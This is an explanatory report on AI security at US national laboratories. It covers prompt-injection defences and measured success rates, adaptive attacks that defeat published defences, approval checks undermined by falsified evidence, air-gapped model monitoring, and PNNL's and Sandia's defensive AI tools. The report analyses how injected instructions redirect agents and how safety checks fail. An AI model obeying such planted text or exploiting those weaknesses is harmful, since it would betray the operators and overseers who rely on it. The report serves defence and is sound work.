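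Separating data from instructions is harder. The simplest approach is to put markers around untrusted text and tell the model not to obey anything inside them, but an attacker can sometimes write text that gets the model to obey anyway. A stronger design uses two models. One sees only the operator's request and writes a plan, which ordinary software carries out. The other reads the untrusted log but has no tools. A note planted in the log can then corrupt the second model's report, but it cannot add a step to the plan.

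Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, tested a system of this kind called CaMeL. It completed 77 per cent of tasks in a standard set with provable security, compared with 84 per cent for an unprotected agent. For an agent that can send email or change settings, the added security is worth this modest loss in task completion. The design suits tasks that an agent can plan in advance, but diagnosing an unfamiliar fault often means reading the log before deciding what to do next.

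Without logs, staff may never learn that an injection happened, though logging does not prevent one. The logs need to record the exact text the agent read, every tool it called, and the versions of the model and instructions. The agent must not be able to edit these records. If the agent keeps notes between sessions, staff should log those too, because an injected instruction could survive in the notes after someone deletes it from the maintenance log.

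### How often injections succeed

*Piloting Claude for Chrome* (2025) reports Anthropic's tests of an early version of Claude that operated a web browser. Across 123 test cases, prompt injections succeeded 23.6 per cent of the time without special protections and 11.2 per cent with them. Even the lower rate is far too high for an agent with access to anything valuable.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) analysed a public contest in which people made 1.8 million attempts to inject instructions into agents built on 22 models. More than 60,000 attempts worked, which is only about 3 per cent, but an attacker can usually try again, and a skilled one learns from each failure.

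Defences have often looked better in their developers' tests than against a determined attacker. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against injections and prompts that make a model break its rules. They adapted their attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Fixed attacks are therefore a poor test of these defences, as they are of predictive models.

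All these measurements date from 2025, and newer models are likely to resist the same attacks better. *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Kelley, 2026) reports that government users could get OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models by August 2026. The published rates also come from web browsing and office work, while an agent that reads alarms has different tools and untrusted text. The laboratory therefore has to measure its own agent's rate.

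A small test with no successful injections proves little. If none of n independent attempts succeeds, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the true success rate is roughly 3/n. After 30 failed attempts, the rate could still be almost 10 per cent, and it takes about 300 to lower the bound to 1 per cent. The bound applies only to the kinds of attack tested, so some testers should be free to invent new ones.

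Attackers may also spread an attack over many exchanges. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (2026), a study of safety checks for grid agents, cites NRT-Bench, a test in which teams of language models acted as operators in a simulated nuclear control room. Persistent red teaming over several turns could make these teams lose critical safety functions. No laboratory is known to run a reactor this way, but the result supports testing whole conversations as well as single messages.

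### Approval based on false evidence

The usual advice is to require a person's approval for any action that could do serious harm, such as opening a breaker. This works only if the person has time to check each action. An operator who must approve 300 routine steps a day will soon approve them by habit, so the laboratory should require approval only for the few actions that are hard to undo.

Software can also check an action. Researchers have built grid agents that send their proposed actions either to a second agent, which tests them in a simulation, or to a conventional physics model, which blocks unsafe ones. However, *Agreement Is Not Assurance* points out that none of the studies it reviews tested what happens when someone corrupts the evidence that both the agent and its safety check use.

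The effect can be large. Suppose that an agent proposes a harmful action 5 per cent of the time, and a separate check misses 5 per cent of those. If the two errors are independent, a harmful action gets through 0.25 per cent of the time. Now suppose that an attacker has falsified the breaker readings in 1 per cent of cases, and that false readings always mislead both. The total becomes

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0125

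or 1.25 per cent, five times as high. A second check that is just as good but uses the same readings would reduce the total only to about 1.01 per cent. An operator who approves the action after looking at the same screen is, for this purpose, another such check.

A check with its own source of evidence would be much more effective. Before the laboratory lets an agent open a breaker, an operator could read a meter that does not report through the same controller, or call someone at the substation. Testers could include this in configuration transfer by falsifying one data source at a time and counting how many harmful proposals the safety check lets through.

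### Models on isolated networks

Users of Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, cannot rely on OpenAI to notice a problem, because the laboratory's computers have no connection to the wider internet. OpenAI representatives brought o3's weights to the laboratory in May 2025 in locked metal briefcases, with armed security, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. In August, the laboratory moved Venado to a secure network for weapons research.

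Anthropic, the vendor in one such arrangement, told an appeals court in its case against the Pentagon that it cannot manipulate Claude once the model is running on classified military networks, according to AP's *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology* (2026). Axios reported that the company also said it had no "kill switch" and could not see how people used the model, and that the Pentagon could test models before deploying them. Anthropic had a legal interest in saying so, because the government had called it a sabotage risk. But its lack of access is what one would expect on a network with no outside connection, and the same should hold for a laboratory's isolated network.

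Network isolation protects against some attacks, since an injected instruction cannot make an agent send files to an outside address if there is no route to one. But CSIS warns that isolated networks "are not immune to cyberattacks", and staff still bring in papers, software and equipment manuals, any of which could contain planted text. An agent that followed this text could alter a record, or copy one weapons project's files into a folder that people on another project can read. Many of those people have a security clearance but no need to know about the first project, so this would be a breach even though nothing left the building.

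Isolation also removes a safeguard, because the vendor cannot see users' requests the way Anthropic could during the 2025 hacking campaign. Only the laboratory could detect an insider who used the model to gather secrets outside their own project.

Updates can also arrive late. If Venado was still running the o3 weights from May 2025 when GPT-5.6 reached connected government users, its model was 15 months behind. In June 2026 the NNSA (2026) announced a cloud for secret weapons data, set up with Amazon. A shared cloud could reduce these delays by letting staff install and test a new model once for several sites.

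### What the laboratory has to monitor itself

An isolated model's weights do not change, but its accuracy can still drift. For example, if the laboratory revises a safety procedure, an answer that was correct in March may be wrong in June. Staff can detect this by regularly testing the model on a set of questions and updating the questions and correct answers as the work changes. They should also keep one set unchanged, to distinguish changes in the model from changes in the test.

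The fixed weights make tampering easier to detect. Staff can compute a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the weights file, and compare it each day with the hash of the delivered version. Any difference is an error or an attack. The hash covers only the weights, so staff need to check the instructions, tools and reference documents separately. It also cannot reveal a backdoor that was in the model before delivery.

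Laboratory staff have to do the vendor's work of checking users' questions and agents' actions for signs of misuse, such as one account asking about many unrelated weapons projects. The reviewers need suitable clearances, and the laboratory has to protect the logs, which become a collection of secrets. It may be safer to keep each project's logs separate and show reviewers only counts and alerts until they have a reason to read the text.

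Somebody also needs to read the vendor's security notices on a connected computer, decide which apply to the isolated version, and carry the information across. Otherwise an attack could become public without the people running the model knowing about it.

Finally, the laboratory needs a plan for working without the model. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox that he "was surprised how fast people became dependent on it". If switching off a suspect model would halt several projects, managers will be slower to do it. Having a tested older version or an ordinary search tool as a backup would make the decision easier.

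### Freezing or updating

Test results for a frozen model stay valid for longer. If the alarm agent diagnosed 92 per cent of episodes correctly in January, the same model with the same instructions and tools should do about as well in June on similar episodes. Scientists can also repeat an old analysis with the model that first produced it. The vendor of a connected service, however, may change the model from one day to the next. The June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security requires government approval for material changes to models that personnel depend on.

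Freezing a model gives attackers more time to learn how to exploit it. Anyone who can use the commercial version can practise on it, and an injection that works there may well work on the laboratory's copy. The vendor may have fixed the weakness in its newer models long before the laboratory installs one.

Updating more often helps, up to a point. Suppose that importing and testing a new version takes L months, and that the laboratory installs the latest available version every T months. The average age of the model in use is then

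L + T/2

If L is one month, updating every six months gives an average age of four months and requires two rounds of testing a year. Updating every two months halves the average age but triples the testing. Monthly updates would double the testing but reduce the average age only to a month and a half, because the delay for importing and testing makes up most of that age. At that stage, faster testing helps more than more frequent updates, which is an argument for automated testbeds like Stormbreaker.

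An average score is not enough to approve an update. In the invented alarm test, the newer model diagnosed 188 episodes correctly and the older one 184. The newer model could have fixed 16 of the older model's errors and made 12 new ones. Engineers should read those 12. If three of them are transformer fires that the newer model classified as routine maintenance, the laboratory should keep the older model or restrict the newer one, even though the newer one scored higher overall.

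Staff can run both versions on live alarms for a few weeks, letting only the old one act. This also gives them recent episodes to test on, which matters if the recorded ones are several years old. They can keep the old version afterwards in case they need it again.

Staff can fix some weaknesses without changing the model's weights. If a notice describes a prompt injection that makes agents close alarms, staff can remove the alarm-closing tool the same day and spend the following month testing a new model. For an agent that controls equipment, it seems sensible to freeze the model between thorough tests and change its permissions as soon as a weakness appears. An assistant that only drafts text can be updated sooner because a person can discard a bad draft. A weapons project may want to keep one version of a model until its calculations are finished, provided the model has no tools that an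 injected instruction could misuse.

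## Using AI to defend a laboratory's own network: the Pacific Northwest case

Any large network has more known flaws than its staff can fix at once, so they have to choose which to fix first. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), an Office of Science laboratory in Washington state, has built an AI system called MERU to help its own security staff choose. Joseph Aguayo, the laboratory's deputy chief information security officer, wants it to answer the question "What 10 things can I do today to protect my network?", according to PNNL's *AI Effort Moves from Novelty to Front Lines* (2026).

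PNNL announced in March 2026 that MERU had moved from research into its computing operations. The laboratory reported promising early results, including faster identification of urgent threats, but gave no figures. The move may be incomplete. SIGNAL Media's *National Lab Makes Science and AI-Enabled Cybersecurity Move Faster* quotes Mahantesh Halappanavar, the computer scientist who led the research, describing regular use in production as "the next main thing."

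### A map from flaws to attacks

MERU is built on a knowledge graph, which stores things as nodes and the relationships between them as links. Its public part joins four databases. The National Vulnerability Database lists more than 330,000 specific flaws, and the Common Weakness Enumeration sorts flaws into about 1,000 kinds of mistake. The third describes more than 500 general attack patterns, and the fourth, MITRE ATT&CK, records techniques that real intruders have used.

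*V2W-BERT* (Das, Serra and colleagues, 2021), an early paper from the same research, gives the example of a 2004 flaw that let attackers run their own database commands. The flaw's record includes the product and the consequence but not how to prevent such attacks. Linking the record to the weakness "SQL injection" shows programmers the cause, which is that the program passes special characters to a database without making them harmless. Programmers who correct that habit can prevent many separate flaws.

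The private part of the graph describes the laboratory's own network. PNNL can connect it to the public part without sharing internal data, but has not published how it matches flaws to machines. VulnScopper, a comparable system in *Unveiling Hidden Links Between Unseen Security Entities* (2024), links each flaw to standard names for the affected products. If a laboratory's inventory uses the same names, software can quickly find every listed machine with a new flaw, but it will miss any machine that isn't in the inventory.

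MERU can also take in news and vendors' warnings, so a report that attackers have started exploiting a flaw can affect that flaw's priority. Aguayo's team sends the organised information to defenders several times a day.

Staff can search the graph by asking questions in English. A language model converts each question into a database query and writes an answer from the results. *Retrieval Augmented Generation for Robust Cyber Defense* (Rahman, Piryani and colleagues, 2024) compares an early version of this system with an ordinary language model. When asked about a 2021 Windows flaw, the ordinary model wrongly answered that no attack patterns were associated with it, while the version with the graph listed several. Rahman and colleagues published only four such questions, too few to estimate how often the system is wrong.

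### Predicting missing links

The public databases leave out many connections. The 2024 graph had 245,125 nodes and 270,093 links, and 260,888 of the links joined flaws to weaknesses. Only 272 joined attack patterns to ATT&CK techniques, so at least 343 of the 615 attack patterns had no such link. A search that starts from a flaw can therefore reach a dead end even when intruders have a well-known way to exploit it.

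Das and colleagues trained a language model to predict links between flaws and weaknesses. It reads a flaw's description u and a weakness's description v, and calculates

l = F(u, v)

where l is close to 1 if the two probably belong together and close to 0 if they do not. The model first scores the flaw against 34 broad weaknesses and picks the best match. It then chooses among the narrower weaknesses below that one, and continues until there are none left. Because it reads descriptions, it can also try to match a flaw to a weakness that was absent from its training data.

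The researchers had 82,382 labelled flaws. In their main test, they trained the model on flaws from 1999 to 2017 and tested it on later ones. They also ran an easier test in which they divided flaws from all years at random.

| Flaws in the test | Best prediction correct | Correct answer among up to 20 predicted paths |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection from all years | 89.2% | 97.2% |
| 2018 | 83.6% | 94.4% |
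| 2019 to May 2020 | 73.5% | 91.5% |

The random test overstates the accuracy a defender could expect, because a defender never has training data from the future. The other two rows show drift in a defensive model, with accuracy falling by ten percentage points between the nearer and the later period. Adding the 2018 flaws to the training data raised the last result from 73.5 to 76.7 per cent. Among the 2018 flaws, the model's top prediction was correct for 48 per cent of those involving rare weaknesses, which had 100 or fewer training examples, compared with 89 per cent of those involving common ones.

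*Towards Automatic Mapping of Vulnerabilities to Attack Patterns using Large Language Models* (Das, Dutta and colleagues, 2023) added the step from weaknesses to attack patterns. The system was up to 87 per cent accurate at linking vulnerabilities to weaknesses and up to 80 per cent accurate at linking weaknesses to attack patterns. If the errors are independent, it gets both steps right up to about 70 per cent of the time (0.87 × 0.80). PNNL's *New AI Model Aims to Plug Key Gap in Cybersecurity Readiness* (2023) reports that training data was scarce, because people had linked fewer than 1 per cent of vulnerabilities to specific attacks, and that the researchers warned the method needed wider testing.

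These figures belong to MERU's predecessors, and PNNL has published no accuracy figures for MERU itself. Its team is now working on questions whose answers depend on several missing links at once. Neo4j's *Complex Querying of Cyber Knowledge Graph for Robust Cyber Defense* outlines the method, which combines the graph's recorded links with Query2Box. Query2Box gives every item a position in an abstract space, represents a question as a box in that space, and returns the items in or near the box. Because Query2Box nearly always returns something, staff need to know which links a person recorded and which a model predicted.

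### An invented ranking

PNNL has not published MERU's ranking formula. A simple formula multiplies the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next month by the harm they would do. All the figures in this table are invented.

| Machine with the flaw | Published severity (out of 10) | Chance of exploitation | Harm (out of 100) | Chance × harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument controller with no network connection | 9.8 | 0.1% | 90 | 0.09 |
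| Internal file server | 8.1 | 2% | 80 | 1.6 |
| Public registration server, flaw already under attack | 6.5 | 20% | 30 | 6.0 |

Ranking by published severity puts the instrument controller first and the registration server last, but multiplying the chance of exploitation by the resulting harm reverses the order. Although the estimates are rough, the controller would score only 0.9 even if its chance of exploitation were ten times as high.

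A change to the network can matter more. If an engineer connects the controller to the internet for a software update, its chance of exploitation might rise to 10 per cent and its score to 9.0, the highest of the three. The harm figures also depend on the network. If the registration server holds a password that works on the file server, its harm figure of 30 is too low.

Now suppose that at noon a vendor warns that intruders are exploiting the file server's flaw. The server's chance rises to 10 per cent and its score to 8.0, so it moves ahead of the registration server on the list. Staff who get a new list every few hours would see the change that afternoon, while staff who get one weekly might wait six days.

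### Rebuilding attacks with ALOHA

A second PNNL system, ALOHA, recreates known attacks so that defenders can test their protections. In January 2026, Axios' *National labs are quietly making breakthroughs in AI-powered cyber defense* explained how it works. An analyst describes an attack in ordinary language, and Anthropic's Claude expands the description into a sequence of steps. Caldera, free software for simulating intrusions, runs the steps against an isolated test network. ALOHA checks whether each step worked and tries something else if it did not. The analyst can then change a defence and replay the attack.

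PNNL tested ALOHA on a simulated water treatment plant that it operates for CISA. PNNL's *Generative AI Speeds up Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) reports that defending the plant against an attack of more than 100 steps took three hours, while rebuilding such an attack would usually take weeks. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* describes the time saving as PNNL's own estimate. In SIGNAL Media's *AI Reinvents Complex Cyber Attack Replication for Critical Infrastructure Protection*, Kristopher Willis, one of the researchers, said that ALOHA needs about an hour to rebuild the attacks in the Conti ransomware gang's leaked manual, which took a person 20 to 30 days.

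Both comparisons measure how fast ALOHA rebuilds attacks. PNNL did not publish the number of attacks that succeeded before and after the defenders made changes, which would show how much the plant's security improved.

During one run, a prepared tool for bypassing a Windows security feature failed, and Claude used a different known method instead. A determined intruder might do the same, so this makes the test more demanding. But if defenders block one step and ALOHA finds a way around it, they learn that the block is not enough, not whether it would have stopped the original attackers. To find out both, they could run the attack twice, once with fixed steps and once with freedom to improvise.

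The test, run in summer 2025, used Claude Sonnet 4, which newer models have long since surpassed. Both ALOHA and an attacker would probably do better with a current model.

### Locating an attack on the grid

Sandia's C2E2 deals with a later stage, when an attack on the power grid is already under way. An earlier Sandia system could detect such attacks but could not locate them. Locating an attack is hard because it requires knowing how the equipment and computers connect, and because a careful attacker may keep every reading within its normal range.

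The team first spent two months preparing data by hand and achieved 85 per cent accuracy in detecting threats, according to Sandia Lab News' *Fighting AI with AI to keep the lights on*. They then had a language model prepare the data. It takes a written description of the components and their connections, together with physical measurements and network data, and produces a clean dataset for a conventional machine-learning model, which detects and locates threats. Training now takes a couple of hours, and accuracy has risen to 95 per cent.

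The Department of Energy applies the 95 per cent figure to both detection and location. A utility would need separate figures for missed attacks, false alarms and wrong locations, because attacks are so rare that a system which never raised an alarm could be more than 95 per cent accurate.

The language model might also invent data, a problem the team has not solved. The conventional model would treat an invented reading like any other, so it could confidently report an attack that was not happening or miss a real one. An ordinary program could catch some of these errors by checking that every measurement in the clean dataset appears in the original records.

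Sandia had not tested C2E2 with a utility when Lab News described it. In August 2026, Sandia National Laboratories' *Multiple teams receive funding to protect energy infrastructure against AI-enabled threats* announced two relevant projects. GANDALF builds on C2E2 and will develop ways to measure its synthetic data. CALYPSO will show operators how confident a model is and explain the causes of a threat.

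### From alert to retest

A laboratory could combine ranking with attack testing in a repair loop. PNNL has not announced that it connects MERU and ALOHA this way, but the registration server shows how the loop could work.

The server is first on the morning list. An analyst checks whether it uses the feature that contains the flaw. If it does not, she records this in the private graph, and the flaw drops down the list. The record should expire when anyone changes the server's settings, or the flaw could stay near the bottom after it has become dangerous.

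If the server does use the feature, an administrator installs the patch. Staff then replay the attack against a copy of the patched server. The attack might still work, for example because nobody restarted the server and the old program is still running. In that case, the flaw should keep its place on the list, although a ranking based on the patch record would have marked it as fixed.

PNNL's researchers want to extend ALOHA to this last step. They plan to use it to turn evidence of a flaw into a working attack, test whether a vendor's patch stops that attack, and look for ways around the patch.

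### How the defensive AI could fail

An attacker could try to mislead MERU by publishing false threat reports. Suppose the chance of attackers exploiting a certain flaw is 2 per cent, or odds of 1 to 49, and each independent report of an attack triples the odds. Five reports multiply the odds by 3⁵ = 243, which raises the chance to 83 per cent. But if five websites have copied one false claim, they should count as one report, and the chance should be about 6 per cent. Ten such false alarms could push a real threat off a list of ten.

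Aguayo recommends giving reputable sources more weight and warns that adding poor ones can lower accuracy. This weighting would not catch a false claim repeated by a respected outlet, so the software also needs to trace each report to its origin. *A review of knowledge graph application scenarios in cyber security* (2022) cites earlier work that used such tracing against fake threat reports. *Graph Analytics for Cyber-Physical System Resilience Quantification* (2025) mentions a related method, truth discovery, for correcting false data injected by attackers. PNNL has not published a test of MERU with planted reports. It licenses MERU to outside companies, and an attacker who obtained a copy could learn which false reports change the ranking.

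An intruder who stole the private graph would have a list of the laboratory's unfixed flaws, ranked by usefulness to them. The graph therefore needs at least as much protection as the most sensitive machine it describes.

Analysts may also stop checking the flaws that the daily list leaves out. Staff could review a random sample of these. If MERU has ranked 5 per cent of the omitted flaws much too low, a sample of 60 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of those misranked flaws. Rahman and colleagues' system helps somewhat by basing its answers on records that the analyst can inspect, but an analyst in a hurry may not open them.

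Priorities learned from past attacks can go out of date. Among the AI-using hackers Anthropic identified, the share it rated medium or high risk rose from 33 to 56 per cent in less than a year. A model trained on attacks by people might rank obscure servers low because human intruders rarely target them, but Artex's agents attack them readily. The laboratory's own records can reinforce the mistake. If staff monitor the top-ranked machines most closely, they will detect most attacks there, and a model trained on those detections will rank the same machines highly again.

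Das and colleagues tested one safeguard against outdated knowledge. The system could refer a flaw to an expert when it could not match the flaw to any known weakness with at least 90 per cent confidence. This would have referred 31 per cent of the flaws whose weaknesses were missing from the training data, but only 3 to 5 per cent of those with common weaknesses. The safeguard is useful, but it would have missed most of the unfamiliar flaws.

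### Whether ranking or repair is the bottleneck

In December 2021 researchers disclosed Log4Shell, a flaw in a free logging component that programmers had built into a huge range of software. According to PNNL, attackers made more than a million attempts to exploit it within 72 hours. Laboratories could recognise the urgency without AI, but it was difficult to find and repair every product that contained the component. A system like MERU could have helped find these products if the inventory recorded the components inside each one.

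Ranking is more useful for flaws that get less publicity. Suppose 30 flaws affecting a laboratory appear each day, attackers will exploit three of them, and staff can fix 25. If staff choose at random, they leave on average one dangerous flaw unfixed every two days, or about 180 a year. With a perfect ranking they leave none, although the backlog still grows by five flaws a day.

If AI enables attackers to exploit 28 of the 30 flaws, even a perfect ranking leaves three dangerous ones unfixed each day, or almost 1,100 a year. Staff could reduce that number only by making more repairs. Ranking is therefore most valuable when staff can fix all the flaws that attackers will use but not all the flaws that exist, and AI is making that situation less common.

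The FBI wants organisations to improve both. According to CyberScoop, FBI official Colleen Ferranti said in September 2026 that organisations could no longer patch quarterly and should patch continuously, based on risk. With quarterly patching, a fix waits about 45 days on average to be installed, no matter how well staff have ranked it. Even at the laboratory in the earlier example, which took 14 days to install a patch, a warning that arrived six hours sooner would shorten the wait by less than 2 per cent, while halving the installation time would save a week.

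For most laboratories, then, repair is probably the tighter limit. Another FBI official, Jason Bilnoski, said that attackers were still exploiting organisations' neglect of basic measures, and Aguayo agrees that AI does not remove the need to keep an inventory and fix things regularly. Continuous patching is also risky because a faulty update could stop an experiment or damage data. Automated retesting could reduce that risk if it checked both that the attack failed and that the machine still worked. If staff cannot patch a machine quickly, a high ranking should prompt them to restrict access to it until they can.
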